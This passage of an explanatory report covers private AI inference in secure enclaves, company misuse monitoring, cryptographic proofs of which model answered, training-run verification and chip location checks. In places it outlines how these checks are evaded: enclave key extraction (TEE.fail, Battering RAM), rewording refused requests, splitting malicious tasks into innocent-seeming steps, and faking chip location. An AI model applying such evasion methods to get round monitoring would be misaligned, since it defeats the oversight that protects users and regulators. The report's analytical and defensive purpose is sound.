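The phone cannot determine whether a program handles messages as promised, so it relies on the log, which serves a purpose similar to Certificate Transparency. Meta could still write a version that copies messages, but phones would reject it unless Meta logged it, and Meta has promised to give researchers the programs it logs, so they could discover the copying. The log is a simpler list than the certificate logs, so users depend more on Cloudflare to maintain it honestly.

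### What users still have to trust

Alice has to trust AMD and Nvidia, whose chips enforce the isolation and sign the reports. She also has to trust that the software has no security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them serious, that the security firm found in WhatsApp's system before its launch.

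The machine loaded some settings after the processor had taken the software's fingerprint, so a dishonest employee could have used a setting to load a program that copied every message, and the report would still have looked correct. The report also did not yet include the phone's random number, so someone who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely. Finally, the system accepted the processor's own claim about which security updates it had, so a compromised processor could have reported updates it lacked.

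Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can protect AI features, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

Outsiders can't check everything. Meta lets eligible researchers inspect its programs, but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. Trail of Bits found that it is still difficult to rebuild the programs from source code, which researchers want to do to confirm that the published code matches what runs. NCC Group (2025) also reviewed the system, but had limited time and examined code that Meta was still changing. Meta also writes the app that performs all these checks on Alice's phone, and could remove them with an update, just as it could remove WhatsApp's encryption.

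### Attacks on the hardware

Whoever runs a data centre can physically open its machines. In October 2025 a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium published Battering RAM, an attack that uses a $50 device placed between the processor and its memory. The attack defeated Intel's and AMD's protections on machines with an older type of memory.

TEE.fail, published the same month by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm Synkhronix, worked on newer memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. For speed, the processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. The researchers recorded the encrypted traffic and used repetitions in it to work out the secret keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid report for a machine that has no protection. Intel and AMD responded that their products do not claim to stop physical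 attacks like these.

Some attacks need no physical access. StackWarp, which researchers at the CISPA centre in Germany disclosed in January 2026, let the operator of a server with AMD processors interfere with programs inside an enclave. AMD issued a fix. The phone checks the processor's version because updates can repair flaws like this, though they cannot easily change how a chip encrypts its memory.

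Meta also acknowledges that the Nvidia H100 chips running its models do not encrypt their memory or the links between them. It relies partly on nobody selling equipment that can tap such fast links. That is a weak defence in the long run, and Meta is considering newer Nvidia chips that encrypt the links.

If phones accepted reports from any genuine AMD processor, an attacker could buy one, extract its signing key at home and pose as Meta. Meta now publishes the identities of the processors it has authorised, so phones should reject reports from any others. On the machines Apple rents from Google, the attestation of any component that could leak users' data depends on at least two independent manufacturers, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. An attacker would have to defeat the protections of each.

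Even with these weaknesses, enclaves make spying much harder. On an ordinary server, an employee with the right password may be able to read a particular person's chats, and a court can order the company to hand over its records. To read messages sent to Private Processing, Meta would have to tamper with hardware or publish malicious software, and even then it could not easily target a particular person.

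### Who offers private inference

| Service | When it applies | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Automatically, when an Apple Intelligence request needs a larger model than the device can run | Anyone can examine the published programs, and researchers can apply to use live test machines |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Automatically, for certain features on Pixel phones | An outside auditor reviewed the initial design |
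| WhatsApp's Private Processing | When a user chooses an AI feature that uses it | Eligible researchers can examine the programs, but not the models |
| Confer | Every chat | Anyone with the skills can check the code on the server |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | For businesses that buy it | An Intel service checks each attestation, and Cohere plans to publish its server software |

Apple built a cloud system for tasks that are too demanding for a phone. Because Apple had long told customers that processing on the device protected their privacy, its *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody except the user see the data, not even Apple's staff, and that the system not keep it after replying. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) judged the design far better than many others, but pointed out that Apple could keep the deletion promise only if it did not train models on the requests.

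The service first ran only on Apple's own chips. In 2026 Apple began moving its most demanding requests to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, where models developed with Google's Gemini technology process them. Apple devices still send requests only to servers running software that Apple has approved. The full set of protections was not in place when the summer preview began, and Apple said it would add them gradually.

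Google similarly wanted to use its large Gemini models for features that people expect to run privately on their phones. Google's *Private AI Compute* gives the examples of Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and the Recorder app, which summarises transcripts. According to Google, the ordinary processors use AMD's enclaves, while its own AI chips run on a hardened platform that it calls comparable to an enclave. Google makes and operates those chips and writes their software. TechInformed reports that an external auditor validated the initial design. That auditor, NCC Group, concluded in 2025 that Google had limited the risks to users' data well, except for the risk that Google as a whole organisation might decide to expose it.

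Meta cannot read WhatsApp messages, so it could not offer AI summaries of them in the usual way. When Meta (2025) first described Private Processing, it listed optional use as a requirement. On 13 May 2026, five days after removing encrypted chats from Instagram, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode for private conversations with its Meta AI chatbot. *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (Chan, 2026) reported that Meta wanted to ease people's worries about sharing sensitive information. Users have to choose the mode, and Meta can still read ordinary conversations with the chatbot.

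Moxie Marlinspike, who helped bring encryption to WhatsApp, built Confer as a private alternative to ChatGPT and Claude. Confer encrypts conversations with a key that stays on the user's device, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. A user in the Privacy Guides forum thread *Confer* listed a free plan with 20 messages a day and a full plan at about $35 a month, which the user found a bit expensive.

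Anthropic, which makes Claude, has studied private inference but does not offer it to ordinary users. It published design principles with the security firm Pattern Labs in 2025. In October 2026 it bought Opaque Systems, whose technology lets AI systems work on sensitive data inside protected hardware (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). LeMagIT, in *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026), expects Anthropic to use the technology for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with a customer's data.

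OpenAI said in November 2025 that its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device. At the time, it was fighting a demand from The New York Times for 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. If OpenAI had been unable to read those conversations, it could not have handed them over.

### What it costs

Running a model in an enclave now adds little overhead. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models) to support enclaves, and that the ordinary processor beside it also needs one because it handles the user's text. The two chips have to encrypt everything they send each other, which takes time.

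*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that confidential computing reduced performance by less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model. With larger models and longer texts the loss was close to zero, because the GPU spent a smaller share of its time waiting for data.

This figure leaves out some disadvantages of keeping no records. An ordinary chatbot can store its intermediate calculations and continue from them when the user writes again. WhatsApp's system discards them, and the phone resends the whole conversation with each new message. If each exchange adds 500 tokens (words or parts of words), the model processes 27,500 tokens over ten exchanges instead of 5,000. Engineers also find faults more slowly when they cannot look at the requests that caused them.

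Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, because the server would calculate on data that stay encrypted. In a toy example limited to addition, Alice wants a server to add 3 and 5 without learning either number. She adds a secret 40 to the 3 and a secret 17 to the 5, then sends 43 and 22. The server returns 65, and she subtracts 57, the sum of her secret numbers, to get 8.

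A real scheme must also support multiplication. Each multiplication adds noise to the encrypted data, and the server has to run a slow step to reduce the noise before it prevents the answer from being decrypted correctly. The server must also replace simple operations, such as picking the larger of two numbers, with long chains of additions and multiplications.

*Cachemir* (2026) reports one of the fastest results for generating text under homomorphic encryption. The method took a little under 100 seconds on a GPU to produce one token with Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards. At that speed, a 200-token reply would take about five and a half hours. Without encryption, a GPU producing 50 tokens a second would finish in four seconds, about 5,000 times faster. The method was 67 times faster than an earlier one on the same kind of processor, so the gap is narrowing, but it is still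 far too large for a chatbot. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) had already ruled out homomorphic encryption for AI services because it was too slow.

### Which conditions for wide adoption exist

Private inference shares several advantages with WhatsApp's encryption. Apple and Meta control both the servers and the software on the phone, so they can add it without asking users to manage keys. It requires little extra computation. The companies also needed it to offer certain products without breaking a promise.

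Business customers have added to the pressure for AI services whose operators cannot read the requests. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, September 2026) linked Cohere's launch to public disputes over what OpenAI and Anthropic saw and kept. The same month, *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, in Tom's Hardware, described large companies limiting their use of AI to protect their intellectual property. These customers can switch providers, as foreign clients of American cloud companies could after the Snowden disclosures.

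Enclaves can also keep a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from thieves and from the cloud company that hosts it, which gives AI companies a motive to use them that is unrelated to users' privacy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a RAND report strongly recommends such hardware for models whose theft would be dangerous. If AI companies buy the hardware to protect their models, protecting users' requests as well will cost less. But the two uses need separate designs, and a company could protect its model while reading every request.

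These defaults fit the earlier finding that companies resist giving up data they already use. Private inference is automatic on Apple devices and Pixel phones, where the alternative was often to process the data on the phone, without the company seeing it. It is optional for Meta's chatbot, whose ordinary conversations Meta can use for advertising. Meta therefore gives up only the conversations that people choose to make private, and the experience of Instagram and Telegram suggests that few people will make that choice.

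HTTPS spread to reluctant sites with the help of a gatekeeper, a shared standard and a visible warning. AI services have none of these:

- **A gatekeeper.** Apple and Google could use their app stores to put readable AI services at a disadvantage, but neither does. Google also competes with those services, so a rule against them could raise the same objection as the Privacy Sandbox.
- **A shared standard.** Any browser can check any site's certificate. WhatsApp's app can check only Meta's enclaves, and Apple's devices only Apple's. Some open projects are trying to change this. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* describes OpenPCC, a free framework modelled on Apple's design, and Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with the Tinfoil project to build similar tools in public.
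- **A warning.** WhatsApp tells people when it uses Private Processing, but no phone or browser tells them that an AI company can read what they are about to type.

A warning would probably be premature, because people would see it almost every time they used a chatbot. A warning on every HTTP site would have had the same problem in 2014. Companies first need a standard they can adopt to avoid the warning.

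### Catching misuse without reading everything

Companies also read requests to improve their models and to catch people who misuse them. Apple's noisy telemetry can partly replace this for the first purpose, since it reveals what users commonly ask without revealing who asked. Misuse is harder to handle because the company needs to find particular people. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an AI system when its own operator cannot see the questions.

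The dispute resembles the one over child abuse in encrypted messages, but an AI company can be more involved in a crime than a messaging service such as WhatsApp, because its model may write the criminal's software rather than only carry the criminal's messages.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues for monitoring. It reports attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it by people using legitimate business customers' stolen passwords. It argues that such thefts are hard to detect unless someone can see that an account is behaving abnormally. Checking requests one at a time may also miss a careful attacker. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude for espionage, partly by splitting the work into small tasks that each seemed innocent.

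For these reasons, Anthropic began in June 2026 to keep business customers' conversations with its new Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days. This included customers whose contracts had promised zero data retention, which means discarding requests after processing them. Anthropic did not change the terms for its other models, and it already kept consumers' conversations.

Customers objected, and on 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise developed with more than 100 of them. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys, and Anthropic's software searches them for signs of misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that any alert goes to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads it. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in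 stages from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could return to zero retention. The Stack compares the system to a policy OpenAI introduced in August.

This works well against a thief who has stolen an honest company's password, because the company wants to know about the misuse. It does little about a customer who is the attacker, since that customer would receive the alert. Businesses also have to investigate for themselves, and a small firm may not have the staff. The arrangement controls only who stores the records. The servers still handle each request in readable form, so customers have to trust Anthropic in a way that Private Processing tries to make unnecessary.

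Meta's design suggests another compromise, which is to check for misuse inside the enclave. Private Processing can run models that classify a user's request, and the components that Meta logs include thresholds for "integrity checks". The system could refuse a dangerous request without reporting it to anyone. Meta also hides how much data passes between these components, so that its staff cannot infer the result from the traffic.

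However, an attacker whose request is refused can easily reword it and try again, and the enclave cannot detect repeated attempts because it keeps no record of earlier ones. Meta's staff would not learn about new methods of attack either. Having the enclave keep records on users or report them would fix this, but it would also create a channel through which private information could leave. Users would then have to trust whoever decides what counts as misuse, and they could not inspect the rules if the company kept them secret to prevent criminals from evading them. Cryptographers have made much the same objection to scanning messages on people's phones.

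A company could also monitor its more dangerous models more closely, as Anthropic did when it applied its retention rule only to its most capable models. Someone who wants to misuse a weaker model can often download a similar one and run it unsupervised, so reading everyone's requests to that model prevents little harm. Private inference is therefore easy to defend for such models. But people with sensitive questions would have to accept worse answers, because operators would still read more of the requests sent to the best models.

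Consumers have benefited least from these compromises. Anthropic's customer-held storage is for businesses, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy still applies to other subscribers who use Anthropic's most capable models. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and negotiated as a group. A person who asks Claude about an illness has no cloud storage account for the records or security team to receive the alerts.

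## AI systems that outsiders can check

Private inference keeps a company from reading its customers' requests. Verifiable AI is meant to let customers and governments check what the company is doing, which they cannot otherwise see. Someone who pays for a large model may be getting answers from a smaller one. A developer may train a more powerful model than it agreed to, and a chip exported to Malaysia may end up in China.

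| Claim to check | Who wants to know | Leading method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular model wrote this reply | A customer | Cryptographic proof of inference | Works on large open models, at roughly 40–90 times the normal computing time |
| A training run stayed within declared limits | A regulator or rival state | Signed records, with samples recomputed | Research |
| A chip is where the exporter said | The exporting government | Timing the chip's replies to nearby servers | Prototype built; Nvidia's own software is optional |

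### Proving which model wrote a reply

A digital signature is the form of evidence that takes the least computation. Suppose Alice reaches a model through a reseller that might swap in a cheaper one. The model's developer could sign each reply together with her question, and her software could check the signature with almost no computation. But if Alice suspects the developer, the signature doesn't help her, because it comes from the party she wants to check (Song 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). She also can't repeat the calculation, because the developer keeps the model's weights secret.

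A proof of inference doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the usual building blocks, which fit together like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights. It cannot later use different weights that match the same fingerprint.
2. When the model answers Alice, the server keeps the intermediate results of the calculation.
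3. The server proves that these results follow from one another. Most of the work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the answer is a long sum. A method called sumcheck can prove a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds. Each round poses a random challenge, and a server defending a false sum would almost certainly fail one of them.
4. Some steps are not sums. For these, the server proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table of correct pairs.
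5. Alice's software checks the proof against the fingerprint without repeating the calculation.

The proof ties the reply to a fingerprint of the model's weights, but it doesn't show that the model is safe or works well. If a safety institute had tested the model, Alice could connect that test to her reply only if the institute published the fingerprint of the weights it tested.

These proofs have quickly become practical. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still called such proofs infeasible for large models. By November, Solberg had proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU (*Sable*, 2026). Much of the difference comes from proving the whole sequence at once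 instead of proving each token separately, as the old estimate assumed.

The same month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a second system, FlashProve. Anthropic released it as open source, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
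| Largest model proved | Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters |
| Proving time compared with ordinary processing | 41–50 times | 71–93 times |
| Size of a proof | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | The whole reply | One token by default |

Sable suits auditors of models whose weights are already public, because its proofs would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses. FlashProve can protect a secret model, but it doesn't check the random choices that most chatbots make among likely words.

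Both systems also have to change the model, because a proof needs exact arithmetic. Ordinary models use rounded decimal numbers, and the results can vary slightly with the order in which a chip adds them, so both systems prove the computation of a version that uses whole numbers. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top-ranked next token as the original in only 86.3% of positions. On Qwen3 models, though, scores on two standard tests fell by less than two points. A provider has to serve the whole-number version, or the proof will be about a model the customer didn't use.

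Song's system leaves the provider's model unchanged and checks random pieces of the calculation, allowing for rounding. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also samples the calculation. Its method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a calculation that an older system needed 388 seconds to prove, but any single check may miss cheating.

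Customers probably need proofs for only a random sample of replies. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of requests, and an auditor demands proofs for 50 requests picked at random after the provider has committed to its records. The auditor would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of picking at least one substituted reply. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so 50 such proofs would cost about $3.20.

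### Checking a training run

Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning a small part of an existing model takes about 1,000 times as long as running the step. At that rate, proving a three-month training run on the same chips would take nearly 250 years.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving the finished model's score on a test. An auditor chooses the test texts, and the developer proves that the model reaches its claimed score on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof for one test takes about two minutes, however long the training lasted. But the score doesn't show how much computing was used to train the model, which is what a limit on training would probably restrict.

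Recomputing samples of the training run is a better way to check a limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme that could do this. The developer records the code, data and settings, and the chips occasionally sign a fingerprint of the weights they hold, so that the developer cannot invent the record afterwards. Inspectors then re-run parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results with the record. The paper's estimate was that signed fingerprints from chips would take one to five years to be ready.

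Suppose a developer divides its run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 50 of them. If inspectors replay 60 intervals at random, they have about a 96% chance of picking at least one false one, and they use 6% of the original run's computing power. They have to tolerate small rounding differences between the replay and the original, which a careful developer might exploit to cheat.

Inspectors can't detect a secret training run by replaying a declared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes accounting for all large-scale computing. For example, a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the declared training run accounts for only 5 million, the developer has to explain the other 2.2 million to inspectors. This check would miss chips that inspectors don't know about, so it depends on knowing where the world's AI chips are.

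All of this is still research. The *AViD Workshop 2026*, held by the safety organisation FAR.AI, covered recomputation, cryptographic proofs and physical sensors. No law yet seems to require a developer to submit a training run for replay, and there is no international agreement to enforce with such checks.

### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and sends it back. In glass fibre, signals travel about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. They have to go there and back, so a chip that replies after t milliseconds can be at most this far away:

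distance ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t kilometres

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the exporter said the chip would be there too. A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 km away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves little, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a slow connection in Singapore.

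Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could also use private high-speed lines to make a chip seem closer. This works if inspectors calculate distance from the speed of ordinary internet routes, which are slower than a direct cable. Using the physical limit on signal speed instead avoids the problem but requires a landmark near every honest data centre. A smuggler could also break into a landmark, or extract the chip's key and use it to answer from a computer in Singapore, much as researchers have extracted the keys that processors use for remote attestation.

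Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip's software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year. The low end of that annual range is close to the cost of running Let's Encrypt. Researchers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chips.

The check works only after the chip has been installed and connected to a network, so it cannot detect theft during shipping. It also doesn't reveal who is using the chip. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that US lawmakers also worry about Chinese companies remotely using chips in other countries. Those chips would pass every location check.

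Inspectors who visit a data centre can also be deceived. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The case involved $2.5 billion of equipment, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying a report by NBC News.

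### Smuggling brings location checks to Congress

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. It is one of three chip-security bills that Congress may add to the annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December.

The Act might not lead to location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" inspections, and gives it up to a year to impose them. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at short notice, because a smuggler who knows the date can move chips beforehand. The requirement also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", which would let a reluctant department require little.

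The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports this in its summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia announced software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in. However, customers decide whether to use the software, and smugglers would choose not to.

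Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in June to support the Act. They acknowledged that they would benefit from it.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time Huang had acknowledged it. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

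Foreign data centres that have the Commerce Department's standing approval to receive chips must keep inventories and report twice a year, which is the closest thing to an existing legal requirement. No government purchasing rule seems to require proofs of inference yet.

### What operators would gain or lose

Private inference let Apple and Meta offer new features, but verification benefits most operators much less. A company that always serves the model it advertises gains some credibility by proving it, but has to pay for the proofs. A chip buyer gains nothing new by passing a location check, and Nvidia could lose sales to customers who dislike being tracked.

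Operators see little benefit in being checked, much as the owners of small websites saw little benefit in HTTPS. When the benefit of adopting a technology is close to zero, the penalty for not adopting it has to be nearly as large as the burden of adopting it. The penalty has to be even larger for smugglers and dishonest providers, because being checked harms them.

Some developers have a reason to want checks on other companies. Anthropic gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, which could damage the reputation of the model the customer asked for. But signatures would be enough to stop this substitution, and they require a tiny fraction of the computation that proofs do.

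Rival states could also gain from verification if each accepted checks in exchange for checking the other. That bargain, which WhatsApp and website owners did not have, would give a government a reason to impose replays on its own companies, but only after the two states had agreed on a limit.

### Who could act as gatekeeper

Nvidia is the obvious candidate to add location checks. It designs the chips and writes their software, so it could build a check into every new chip, as WhatsApp built encryption into every copy of its app. But Nvidia makes its money selling chips, so it has a conflict of interest like the one Google faced over the Privacy Sandbox.

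The Commerce Department has more reason to act and could make location checks a condition of exporting chips without a new law. Its export bureau has a small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest letting accredited private auditors do some of the work. These auditors would resemble certificate authorities and share their main weakness. If exporters choose and pay them, the auditors have a reason to overlook problems, and somebody would have to discipline them as browser makers disciplined Symantec.

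Cloud companies may be better placed than chipmakers to deploy proofs of inference. Many businesses use AI models through a cloud company, which could generate proofs or signed records for every model it hosts. If a few cloud companies did this, they could cover a large share of customers, as hosting companies did for HTTPS. However, the largest cloud companies also develop or invest in AI models, so their rivals may not trust them in this role.

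Government agencies could create the first market for random proofs by requiring them in contracts for AI services, much as the White House required HTTPS on federal websites. Such a rule would mostly affect the government's own suppliers, but the contracts might pay for tools that others could then use.

Insurers are a weaker candidate. An insurer that covers a hospital's use of AI has a reason to ask which model gave the advice, and could charge less if the hospital had proof. But it would need records of past losses to set the price. Insurers also played no visible part in the spread of HTTPS, encrypted messaging or differential privacy.

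### What would correspond to a free certificate

Let's Encrypt succeeded because its certificates were free, installation was automatic and browsers already accepted them. If chipmakers installed the software at the factory and paid for the landmarks, location checks could meet all three conditions and buyers would have to do almost nothing.

Proofs of inference don't fully meet any of them. Sable and FlashProve are free to download, but running them multiplies the computing bill, whereas HTTPS added almost nothing to Gmail's. There is also no shared format that would let one program check proofs from every provider. Signed replies could come first, because they add little to the computing bill and would give customers' software something to check. Developers could later add occasional proofs that use the same model fingerprints as the signed replies.

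The pressure might come from an embarrassing incident. Chip smuggling is the kind of crisis that was most effective in the earlier cases, because it has publicly embarrassed Nvidia, and Nvidia can change its own chips. If Congress leaves location checks out of the defence bill after Huang's testimony, that will be good evidence that a scandal is not enough when the company that must act doesn't want to.

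AI services have had no equivalent of Firesheep, the add-on that showed anyone how easily they could take over a stranger's account. A free tool that showed customers their provider had quietly switched models might have a similar effect. For training, the equivalent would probably be the discovery of a secret training run. Nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme partly because they concentrated on visiting particular facilities, and they changed their methods after that failure.

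### Where the comparison with HTTPS breaks down

HTTPS protects two parties who both want a secure connection, so website owners never had a reason to fake encryption. Verification has to work against an operator who owns the machines and may be trying to cheat, such as a smuggler who has a reason to fake the machines' location.

Certificate Transparency is a closer comparison, because Chrome imposed it on certificate authorities that would have preferred to hide their mistakes. Proofs of inference can also withstand a hostile operator, and Song's design is built for a provider that lies, colludes and retries without limit. Location checks offer weaker protection, but Avellar and Grunewald argue that checks that make smuggling more expensive are useful even if some smugglers evade them.

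Another objection is that AI changes within months, while HTTPS took about 25 years to cover nearly all browsing. But location checks could spread faster, because most of HTTPS's growth came in the last five of those years and far fewer companies design AI chips than run websites. The checks would reach new chips first, because owners of existing chips could refuse to install the software.

A government can also withdraw a requirement. Lutnick banned census noise with a single order. An act of Congress is harder to undo than an order, but the Chip Security Act would let his department choose the checks, so a later Secretary could weaken them without a repeal. An agreement between rival states might last longer, because a government that stopped admitting inspectors would lose its own right to inspect.

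Foreign buyers may fear that a chip that reports its location to an American company could also let the United States spy on them or switch it off. By itself, a delay check reveals very little about a chip beyond its rough location. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) estimates that the check can place a chip within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify the country in most cases. The check doesn't read any of the chip's data, and the chip doesn't have to obey shutdown commands to answer a landmark.

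But the fear of shutdown is reasonable, because some supporters of location checks also want the power to disable chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes chips that need periodic authorisation to keep working and that lock themselves if someone tampers with them. Foster plans a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip would have to verify that licence before it could connect. Without such a penalty, a location check can only report that a chip is missing, and the smuggler keeps using it. Chipmakers could publish the location software so that buyers can confirm it has no shutdown command, but a later update could add one.
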